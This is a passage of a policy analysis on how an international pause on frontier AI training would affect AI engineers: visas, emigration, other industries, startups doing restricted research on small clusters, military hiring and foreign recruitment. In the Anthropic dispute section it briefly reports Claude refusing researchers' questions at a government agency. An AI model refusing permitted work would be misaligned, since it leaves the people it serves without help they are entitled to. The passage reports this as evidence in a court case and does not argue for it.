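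The letter is good evidence that many staff, including some who run the research a pause would stop, want slowing to be possible, but it is weaker evidence that they would welcome a pause. The 1,224 signatures Mowshowitz counted came from several companies, yet they would be less than a quarter of Anthropic's workforce alone. Signing also carried little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly. The mirror-life-inspired proposal would be a stronger test of opinion, because researchers would pledge to stop capabilities work for some months if enough of their peers at every frontier company did the same. Until people face a choice like that, it's hard to know how many would accept a personal loss.

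People who fear the technology would presumably be less willing to go abroad to keep building it. But the average opinion matters little for emigration, because a few dozen people could be enough to help a foreign program. They would most likely be staff who think the danger is exaggerated and the pause a mistake, and it is almost impossible to tell from the letter how many staff hold that view.

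### Visas

Some engineers might have to leave the United States even if they wanted to stay. The H-1B, a US visa for skilled foreign workers, requires a sponsoring employer. Holders who lose their jobs must find a new sponsor, qualify for another status or leave within 60 days, or sooner if their authorized stay ends first.

Sixty days is a short time for a visa holder to find a new job, even in a normal market. During a pause, many people with the same specialty would be looking at once, in an industry that had just stopped needing it. The sixty days start when the job ends, so engineers whose company kept them on the payroll while idle could stay in the country. The rule probably makes visa holders less likely than citizens to quit and more likely to emigrate if their employer dismisses them.

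It is unclear how many people this affects. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, which suggests that about two-thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. This figure is a poor substitute for the foreign-born share of frontier staff because it covers AI talent in general and records where people studied rather than where they were born. Some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share on H-1B visas must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

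Engineers who had to leave the United States would not necessarily join a program outside the agreement. If China had joined the pause, an engineer who returned there would find the same work banned. The effect on proliferation would depend on whether dismissed engineers' home countries had signed.

### How often people move already

Companies rarely publish how many researchers leave or which rival they join, so there is no reliable figure for how often researchers moved between AI laboratories in 2025 or 2026. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Rapid hiring can explain such a short tenure without high turnover. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, doubling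 about every 8.4 months. At that steady growth rate, the median tenure would be 8.4 months if nobody left and about 7 months if 20 percent left each year. Kedrosky's estimate is too rough to distinguish between these cases.

Anthropic's teams are new, so most people there have had little time to form the lasting partnerships that mattered most in the inventors' patent records. A pause in the near future would therefore break up fewer long partnerships than the company's importance might suggest. Many employees would also still have most of their shares unvested.

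### Would staff defect to a rival?

Before anyone drafted these agreements in detail, people who worried about AI safety asked what would happen if one company paused alone. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the researchers who train frontier models would lose their projects and standing. They could threaten, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, to join a competitor together, and they would take valuable knowledge with them. Because a company that paused would lose people to companies that didn't, its leaders would avoid pausing.

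The post recommends early warning, alternative projects and even years of paid leave. A commenter adds that companies should pay staff in money that keeps its value during a pause. Others doubt that reassigning staff would be so hard, because software companies reorganize often and the people who keep servers running care little what the servers do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will slow development only if the whole industry does, which is consistent with the general worry, whatever Anthropic's exact reasons.

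A pause that binds every company removes the central step in this argument. A researcher at OpenAI could still move to Anthropic, but would find no frontier run there either. Shares in both companies would probably have fallen, so the rival would have no obvious financial advantage. The strongest remaining offers would come from employers whose business never depended on frontier training, or from employers outside the agreement. Going abroad to keep training is much harder than changing employers in San Francisco, because it can mean moving a family, learning a language and perhaps breaking the law at home.

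Even during an international pause, companies that expect a restart within a year may poach each other's best people to prepare. This would spread little know-how to new countries, but it would break up teams needed for the restart. Staff whose shares had collapsed would also have a strong motive to lobby for an early end to the pause. If the agreement left out a country with a capable AI company, idled engineers would have the same reason to move there as they would to join a domestic rival if their employer paused alone.

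### Ten thousand people

Suppose a pause idles 10,000 people, which is within the range guessed earlier. Anthropic alone has roughly 3,000 technical staff, if they still make up the 56 percent of its workforce that Financial Express reports, though a pause would idle only some of them. If 20 percent of the 10,000 leave their employers within a year, and 2 percent of those 2,000 leavers go to non-participating states, 40 people will have gone there.

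| Share who leave in a year | 0.5% of leavers go outside | 2% go outside | 10% go outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 or 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| 40% | 20 | 80 | 400 |

Neither rate comes from measuring idled engineers. Ordinary labor data could provide a baseline for the 20 percent, because people leave AI companies every year, though a pause could push the rate far from its usual level. No comparable data exist for the 2 percent, because no one has ever banned this work in some countries and left it legal in others. The best guide is what weapons scientists did when their programs closed, but their circumstances were different. The 2 percent is therefore the bigger source of uncertainty, and a fivefold error in it seems entirely possible.

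Visas could also change the number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a third of the 2,000 leavers hold H-1B visas and one in five of those finds no sponsor in time. About 130 people would then have to leave the United States, more than three times the 40 in the example. The total outside the agreement would barely change if nearly all of them went to countries inside it, but would double if 30 percent went to countries outside it.

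The danger also rises faster than the number of people in one country. In the earlier model, 40 people who went to the same country had a 0.84 chance of covering every specialty, 20 had a chance of about 0.24, and 10 had a chance of about 0.01. If the 40 spread evenly across four countries, each country would have only about a 0.01 chance of covering every specialty.

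## Permitted work in other industries and startups

In the examples above, at least nine in ten of the engineers who leave comply with the agreement. Those who keep working will look for employers that can legally use their skills, most obviously companies that own or rent thousands of accelerators for work other than frontier AI.

The MIRI draft's training ceilings would cover those companies too, because they apply to every model, whatever its purpose. A carmaker or an advertising company that wanted a run above 10^24 FLOP would need an exemption. Scher and colleagues suggest exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. They leave other cases to the head of the coalition's technical body, whom either the United States or China could overrule. They also encourage research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials, climate modeling and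 robots for specific tasks, provided it doesn't advance general abilities. An idled engineer's prospects in another industry would therefore depend partly on whether the coalition thinks that industry's models are harmless.

### Advertising and trading

Recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and ads that each user sees, run on some of the largest GPU fleets in the world. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April that Meta had first needed a large order of GPUs to improve Reels, its short-video service, and had doubled the order in case another use came up, which turned out to be language models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also works on both recommendation systems and language models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024)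 reports that ByteDance built a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs after language models took off.

Training a recommendation model for advertising takes much the same engineering as training a frontier language model, so a distributed-systems engineer would recognize nearly all of it. A pre-training researcher would have more to learn, because much of a recommendation model is a huge lookup table of users and items, which has no close equivalent in a language model.

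Meta employed about 74,000 people at the end of 2024, so it could find room for several hundred idled engineers, many of whom would already work there. Meta and Google both train frontier models and sell advertising, so their staff could change teams without changing employer, visa sponsor or share grant. This is probably the easiest way for both companies to keep people, although an engineer who spends five years on ad ranking will have lost some of the skills needed to restart training.

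The draft agreement counts any further training of a model that predates it as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. This could cause trouble for advertising companies, which constantly update their models with data on new clicks. If the coalition added those updates together, a large model might reach the cap fairly soon.

Quantitative trading firms, which forecast prices with statistical models and trade on the forecasts automatically, have far more chips per person. XTX Markets, a London firm, lists over 25,000 GPUs in its research cluster and 300 employees on its website. The firm doesn't specify the type of chip, according to Data Center Dynamics. If they were all A100s, an Nvidia accelerator one generation older than the H100, and ran at half their peak speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The firm says it has also started a machine learning division, XTY Labs,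 and it is building a data center in Finland. Data Center Dynamics gives the first building's capacity as 22.5 megawatts, enough to power roughly 16,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

Jane Street, a larger American firm, already runs tens of thousands of high-end GPUs, according to The Next Web (2026). In April 2026 it agreed to spend about $6 billion more with CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, for capacity that includes Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, Verdict reports.

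Trading firms like XTX can pay very well, but they can't hire many people. If XTX doubled its staff by hiring only idled engineers, it would take 300 of the 10,000 in the earlier example. It would presumably choose very good ones, who would stay in practice on large clusters at no cost to the state. Getting them back for a restart might be slow, though, because trading firms often impose long non-competes.

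Inspection is a bigger problem for a trading firm than for most companies because its code and data are its whole business. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require a developer to report all its training code and data and to get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. On the same assumption about its chips, the XTX cluster would reach that threshold in about 45 minutes. A trading firm might prefer to train only small models, or to move its research and its new hires to a non-participating state. The move would look like an ordinary corporate relocation, and it could bring that state a complete team and the money to equip it.

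### Cars, drugs and weather

In self-driving, Tesla reported at the end of 2024 that it had a cluster of about 50,000 H100s at its Texas factory. At half speed, it would reach the draft's ceiling in about 11 hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about 47 days. Self-driving engineers train networks on enormous amounts of video instead of text, but they face the same problems of data filtering, scaling and hardware failure. People already move between self-driving and frontier AI in both directions. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, led Tesla's self-driving AI team from 2017 to 2022 and returned to OpenAI in 2023.

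If the coalition granted the self-driving exemption, car companies would be among the few places where an engineer could still legally train a very large model. This would make it easier to restart AI development after the pause, but it would also shorten breakout time. Both effects would be limited because a self-driving company probably needs hundreds of machine learning engineers, not thousands. The legal status of robotics is less clear. Scher and colleagues want to allow robots for specific tasks, but several robotics startups are trying to build one model that can control any robot and follow any spoken instruction, and it's hard to say whether that is an application or general AI.

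Drug companies own much less hardware. Eli Lilly announced a system with 1,016 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in October 2025, and Recursion, a drug-discovery company, completed one with 504 H100s in 2024. Recursion then cut about a fifth of its workforce in 2025, which makes it less likely that the industry would absorb thousands of engineers.

Training biology models is a surprisingly close match for pre-training researchers, however. ESM3, a 2024 model from a startup founded by former Meta researchers, learned from protein sequences in much the way a language model learns from text. Its training took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid repeating it without an exemption. With an exemption, biology might preserve more of the rarest skills than any other permitted industry, though only for a small group.

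Weather forecasting needs even fewer chips. Google DeepMind trained GenCast, a forecasting model it published in December 2024, in five days on 32 of Google's own accelerators. Researchers who want more can apply for time on public machines such as JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators that opened in September 2025 and serves climate science among other fields. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one of the leading employers, has only a few hundred staff. The field could employ dozens of data engineers, but they would practice almost none of the skills that a full-scale frontier training run requires.

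### Running the old models

Serving existing models to customers would remain the largest source of permitted work on large clusters. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centers with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses to train and run its Claude models. During a pause, all of that capacity could go to running them, which would keep many distributed-systems engineers and cluster operators busy.

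Two features of the draft would narrow the job. Training with current methods needs much faster links between chips than serving does, so Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit the links to make training impractical. Engineers would spend the pause on clusters that can't train a large model, and would get no practice at keeping thousands of chips synchronized. The ban on better algorithms would also cover the algorithms used to run models, so an engineer who found a much cheaper way to serve a model might have done restricted research, even though the employer wanted it.

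### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, has already gone from a permitted industry to near-frontier training. Liang Wenfeng and his partners founded it in the mid-2010s to trade Chinese shares with machine learning. In 2021 it built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers.

High-Flyer did not design the cluster for large language models. According to An and colleagues, most popular models at the time had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory, so the cheaper version of the A100 was good enough. High-Flyer left room in the servers for direct links between pairs of chips and added them when language models arrived. An and colleagues report that the cluster nearly matched the performance of Nvidia's standard system at about half the cost.

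The savings depended on a lot of software that the engineers wrote themselves. This included a system that combines the weight adjustments from all the chips while they keep calculating, tools that divide a model among machines, a file system for the training data, and programs that save a run's progress and look for failing hardware. Distributed-systems teams at frontier labs do much the same work. If the chips ran at half the speed An and colleagues measured, the whole cluster would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in ten or eleven days.

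Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money, and *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* lists him among its 52 authors. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The training needed only 2,048 accelerators for about two months. Scher and colleagues also count 199 authors on the V3 paper, compared with 1,135 contributors to Google's Gemini 1.5. A trading firm the size of XTX could employ a team as large as V3's.

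Liang has described DeepSeek's researchers as mostly recent graduates and people a few years into their careers, so High-Flyer mainly supplied machines, money and the engineers who ran the cluster, rather than experts on language models. DeepSeek also learned a lot from other companies. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, five of which came from DeepSeek, and he thinks even that share is too high because developers tend to cite their own work. A fund that tried the same thing during a pause would have no new papers from OpenAI or Google to learn from, but it could hire people who had already trained frontier models, which High-Flyer mostly could not.

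A company with a trading cluster trained a near-frontier model in about a year and a half, with few veterans and without breaking any rules. Under an agreement, inspectors would monitor a cluster of that size. A fund in a non-participating state would face no inspections, though it might have trouble buying chips.

### Startups by former laboratory staff

Laboratory staff don't need a pause to leave and start companies. Investors gave several of them very large sums in 2025 and 2026, often before they had a product:

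| Startup | Founders came from | Funding round | Likely position under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 | Could adapt existing models within limits; could not train its own large ones |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million, September 2025 | Materials research encouraged; a general AI scientist doubtful |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI, Google and others | $480 million, January 2026 | Could build products on existing models; new general training methods banned |
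| Ricursive Intelligence | Google, Anthropic | $300 million, January 2026 | Design of better AI chips monitored or banned |
| AMI Labs | Meta | About $1 billion, March 2026 | Depends on whether its new kind of AI might lead to superintelligence |

The last column is a judgment about each company's main plan, which may change. A startup that sells software built on another company's model would be affected least. One that customizes existing models could continue without approval below 10^22 FLOP and with approval up to 10^23, using only methods on an official list. A startup whose selling point is a new way to train general models would lose its business as soon as the pause began.

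Investors would also have reason to leave. The draft forbids member states to fund, host or otherwise assist banned research, and Scher expects investment to shrink as the legal and financial risks grow. But companies that already have hundreds of millions of dollars could carry on for years, and their founders would be under pressure to find a use for the money.

Startups are useful for keeping know-how at home because colleagues often leave together to found them and can later return as a group. Two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with another colleague. A pause could produce many such small companies, each employing part of a training team that a laboratory might later bring back by buying the company.

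### How much research fits on sixteen chips

The same startups would be a likely place for restricted research to continue, because about half of the 36 pre-training innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. He estimated the speed of the hardware used in each innovation's original paper and, where he could, added up the computation in its experiments. A limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, around 10^21 FLOP, would also have allowed about half of them.

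The MIRI draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s is twice the eight in Barnett's finding. At half speed, 16 H100s perform 10^21 FLOP in about a day and a half, so they could run about 250 sets of experiments of that size in a year. Most experiments fail, but a careful team could tolerate many failures at that rate. The equipment would cost about as much as one well-paid engineer.

A startup of idled engineers would also have advantages over a lone hobbyist in doing prohibited research. Its members would know which ideas the big laboratories had tried and which they had not yet tested. They would have a legitimate reason to own accelerators and train small models every day, and an experiment to improve general training methods can look just like one to improve a customer-service model. Some would do prohibited research without meaning to. Inspectors would also have many small companies to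 watch.

Barnett's figures are rough, and he lists several reasons they might mislead. He counts only experiments that appeared in a published paper, and leaves out the compute later teams used to check that an idea still worked in larger models. He could not see closed laboratories' secret methods, and he did not study post-training. The amount of hardware used to develop new ideas has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 each year. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, far more than a startup could own undetected. But Barnett expects that researchers short of chips would design experiments that need less compute, and nobody knows how much they could reduce it.

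### Ideas that only work in large models

The main reply is Scher's point that many ideas fail at scale, and he adds that larger tests are easier to detect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives him considerable support. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. At that scale, the improvements they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain.

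Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models get larger. The more important was replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The other change corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer the team trained had only 29 million parameters.

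At very small scale the ranking can even reverse. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites research in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers in small models. A startup with 16 chips that tested only tiny models might reject the idea that would work best at larger scale.

But the history of the transformer also supports Barnett's side. Its inventors ran all their experiments on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. The startup's legal cluster could repeat those experiments in an hour and a half. The experiments were enough to show that the design was better at translation, but not how much it would matter in models thousands of times larger. A small team can evidently invent something important, and may recognize it as an improvement, without being able to tell how important it is.

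*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the big laboratories often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments, which suggests that they find large experiments worth paying for. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but if it is zero, they achieve nothing without more chips.

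Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power at 2.58 when they counted all research computing equally. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company could run, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither estimate is very reliable, because they had only 27 observations and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the first is right, idled engineers could make real progress on 16 chips, but if the second is right, they would make almost none at the frontier.

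*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, and says it is unclear whether the computation that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Barnett's trend suggests that it grows more slowly, at least for the first round of published experiments. Computation in the experiments he studied grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for the training of notable models.

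Small startups would probably keep finding modest improvements during a pause, and occasionally a large one that they could not easily confirm in their own country. Monitored clusters would run only approved methods, so inspectors would detect a new one as soon as somebody tried to scale it up. The founders could keep the idea until the pause ended, or they could take it to a state with a large cluster and no inspectors, where they could demonstrate its value with one successful run.

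## Defense and intelligence agencies as employers

A government worried about losing these engineers could hire them itself. The United States could do this through direct hiring, short terms of federal service, reserve commissions, the national laboratories or contracts with the engineers' companies. All five channels already exist, but only contracts can take in large numbers quickly.

### How the United States brings engineers in

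The main direct route is Tech Force, a program that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, launched in December 2025. It places early-career technologists in agencies for two years. Its first target was 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). About 500 engineers were at work by November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. Only 10 had started by May and about 60 by June, so it added roughly 90 a month after June. At that rate, Tech Force would need nearly two years to hire the 2,000 leavers in the earlier example.

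The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has its own branch of the program, called War Force. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes engineers who work inside individual military units and have experience with frontier AI. But the job posting on USAJOBS, the federal hiring site, requires experience in fitting software or AI models into an organization, not in training them. Applicants also take a 90-minute coding test. Non-veterans who pass the interview rank behind every veteran who passes. Those hired serve two years, or four at most, with no right to a permanent job. This work would remain legal during a pause, but a pre-training researcher would practice almost none of their specialty.

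Reserve commissions let engineers keep their civilian jobs. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives, including Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201 (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). Three more joined a year later. In its first year the unit advised on munitions supply chains, factory investment and counter-drone technology (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026). These officers still work for companies that may sell to the military, and *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that ethics watchdogs want answers about possible conflicts of interest.

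Seven advisers are too few to be a workforce. The Army has also begun to commission ordinary technical staff as lieutenants and captains, but it typically brings in fewer than 50 officers a year by direct commission, mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. The Navy Reserve began a similar search in June 2026.

The national laboratories are the only government employers with machines near the scale of frontier training. El Capitan, the supercomputer at the Livermore weapons laboratory, has about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100. At half its peak speed, it would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 hours. Contractors run the laboratories, so pay can be set outside the civil service scale, and the laboratories can hire foreigners for unclassified work. A distributed-systems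 engineer would lose less skill there than almost anywhere else in government.

Defense agencies can contract with AI companies instead of hiring their engineers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The engineers keep their salaries, colleagues and code. A government that wanted to keep whole teams together during a pause would probably use contracts like these.

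The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is a committee. It coordinates policy, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, and will not operate as a laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The announcements don't mention hiring engineers. But KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists among its members the two officials who launched War Force, OPM director Scott Kupor and Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, so a proposal to recruit idled engineers could easily start there. The force's head, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has rejected a pause.

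### Pay, clearances and citizenship

Tech Force pays about $130,000 to $195,000 a year, and DefenseScoop puts the top War Force salary at nearly $200,000. Frontier companies often advertise cash salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, plus shares. Anthropic's staff held $48 billion of unvested options in June 2026, or about $9 million per employee, though the distribution is surely very uneven. After the 80 percent fall in the share price imagined earlier, the average would still be about $1.5 million, or nearly eight years of the top War Force salary. A government job would be competitive only for people whose shares had become worthless or whose company had let them go.

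Getting a security clearance takes longer than most job searches. In 2024 and 2025, a Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The Army says it has cut the time for a direct commission from 18 months to about six.

Citizenship requirements exclude more people than low pay or hiring delays do. War Force accepts only US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Agencies can make an exception and give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to classified material, but only up to the Secret level.

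No company publishes the citizenship of its research staff, so the share who are ineligible has to be a guess. In the tracker cited earlier, about two-thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. If a quarter of those people have since become citizens, half of the total are ineligible. If half have, a third are ineligible. But the tracker covers researchers, and companies also employ many cluster operators and software engineers, who are more likely to be American. If only half of all frontier staff came from abroad and half of those are now citizens, the ineligible share falls to a quarter. A third seems a reasonable central guess, with a range from a quarter to a half.

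Some citizens would also fail the clearance investigation, which looks at close relatives abroad, foreign property and recent drug use. Many naturalized researchers have close relatives abroad. The exclusions would affect pre-training research most if its PhD holders are as international as those in universities. So the government would find it easiest to hire the people with the most other options, and hardest to hire the visa holders who might have to emigrate after a layoff.

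### The Anthropic dispute

Contracts avoid most of these limits because the company, not the agency, employs the engineers. But a company can refuse terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, allowing the Pentagon to bar its products from military contracts.

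Anthropic challenged two supply chain risk designations in separate courts, winning one case and losing the other. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, relying on a broader law that the majority read as not requiring bad intent. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November.

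The designation applies to products, so an Anthropic engineer could still apply to War Force. But the Pentagon has cut itself off from one of the country's largest frontier teams over contract terms that the company would probably raise again during a pause.

### Staff protests

Employees have sometimes limited their companies' military work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

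The protests of 2026 achieved less. In February, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over it in March. The signers were a small share of the two companies' employees. The letters concern particular uses of AI, so they are weak evidence of how many people would refuse every government job.

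During a pause, employees who objected to military work would have less leverage, because threatening to join a rival would be much less effective. Those who could afford to quit could still refuse, so the engineers who joined a military project would be more comfortable with weapons work than those who refused, and perhaps less worried about AI in general. This would matter if the same engineers later had to decide whether to obey an order to restart training early.

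### China and Israel

China has fewer of these barriers. Since 2017 Xi Jinping has chaired a commission on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology and people between civilian institutions and the armed forces. Seven universities with historic ties to the defense industry supply many of its engineers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 2019 that around 10,000 of their graduates a year went into defense work. The military also has its own AI researchers, including more than 100 at each of two institutes, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, within a year or so of their founding in Beijing in 2018.

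Much of the rest is contracting. Researchers at Georgetown University counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, spread over about 1,560 organizations. A 2010 law also allows the Chinese government to assign most working-age citizens to defense tasks during a national mobilization, a power that Washington doesn't normally use.

It is unclear how well this works in practice, because a policy of fusion doesn't make talented researchers want military jobs, and private AI companies presumably pay far more. The biggest difference from the United States is citizenship. DeepSeek's researchers are overwhelmingly Chinese citizens, so a rule like the Pentagon's would exclude almost none of them. If both countries wanted to put idled engineers on classified work, China could use nearly all of its engineers and the United States perhaps two-thirds.

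Israel has gone further than either in calling up AI engineers for a particular project. The army conscripts most Jewish Israelis at 18, and it vets and selects technical recruits while they are still at school. Talpiot, its most selective program, takes about 50 a year, puts them through a science degree and keeps them for a total of about nine years. Many others serve in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, and remain liable for reserve duty after they move to technology companies.

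After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel's Unit 8200 used reserve duty to bring in engineers from large technology companies to help build a large language model. The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that the unit had trained the model on intercepted Arabic communications, with a target of about 100 billion words. A co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, confirmed that some of his staff had taken part. The army didn't have to match the engineers' salaries, and they went back to their employers afterward.

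The project also shows that a militarily useful model may need little computation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word fragment that the model reads. Nobody has published the model's size, but if it has 7 billion weights and the 100 billion Arabic words make 150 billion tokens, one pass through the data takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. A model ten times larger would need approval but would still be far below the level at which training is banned.

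### Whether a pause would bind the military

The draft's training ceilings would apply to defense ministries as well as companies, and none of the exemptions Scher and colleagues suggest is for weapons. On a plain reading, Plan A's stop also includes military training runs. Armies could still run their existing models and, under the draft, adapt them within limits, so agencies would still have a good deal of work for AI engineers during a pause.

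Inspection would be the harder problem. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities seems to cover El Capitan, which runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. American officials would have to let a body that includes Chinese inspectors confirm that the machine was not training AI, and China would have to allow the same at its own weapons institutes. Both governments would push for exceptions. An exception for military computers would be especially dangerous because inspectors could not check large clusters where governments are likely to employ idled engineers.

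### Why a reserve looks like preparation

A government has legitimate reasons to hire idled engineers, such as keeping them from emigrating and preserving their skills for a lawful restart. It would also need some of them to check the other side's compliance, since inspectors have to know what a frontier training run looks like. The CIA is already recruiting its largest class of operations officers in 20 years and wants more technical staff, with China as a main reason, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi report *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*.

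The timetable gives a government reason to hire early. If the United States started recruiting only when China gave the four months' notice that Finke proposes, it would still be processing commissions and clearances when the limits ended. A reserve is useful only if the state builds it while the agreement is working, but doing so would look to Beijing the same as preparing to break out.

Countries have used short terms of service to get around arms limits before. In 1808 Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men, and Prussia passed recruits through short periods of training so that it would have more trained soldiers than the limit allowed. To prevent a repeat, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles not only limited the German army to 100,000 but also required ordinary soldiers to enlist for 12 years, so that Germany could not build a reserve by rotation. The army's commanders responded by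 training those 100,000 as future leaders of a much larger force. By the treaty's standard, two-year federal service and part-time commissions are more suspicious than long-term employment. The comparison is imperfect because Prussian recruits practiced soldiering, while engineers in a pause couldn't practice frontier training and would slowly get worse at it.

A rival could learn very little from headcount alone. In the earlier model, 500 engineers fixing software across hundreds of military units would be no threat, but 40 who covered all ten specialties at a site with a large cluster might be. A government that wanted to reassure the other side could report where these engineers work and in which specialties, keep them away from unmonitored accelerators, and let inspectors interview them. Defense laboratories could accept some of these measures. Intelligence agencies would find that much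 harder, because they keep many employees' names secret and would be hiring people to look for violations by the same state that wanted the list.

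## Recruitment by states outside the agreement

States outside the agreement could compete with governments at home for these engineers by recruiting them to train very large models, a job no employer at home could legally offer. In a post about such states, MIRI's governance team argues that few people in the world can advance frontier AI, so programs outside the treaty would gain disproportionately if "even a few of them" moved.

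Whether that is right depends on how well foreign states can attract skilled researchers and whether they have the machines those researchers would need. Most of the evidence on recruitment comes from China, which has recruited scientists from abroad for decades. China would probably be inside the agreement, but its record is still the best guide to how well recruitment offers work.

### What a recruiting state offers

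China's best-known program, the Thousand Talents Plan, started in 2008. Typically, a Chinese university chose the scientist and the state helped pay. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract with a university in Wuhan that offered up to $50,000 a month, about $150,000 for living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. He kept his job at Harvard, and in 2021 a US jury convicted him of lying about his role in the program. The program often allowed or even encouraged recruits to keep their existing jobs, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), and US prosecutors came to see it as a possible channel for espionage.

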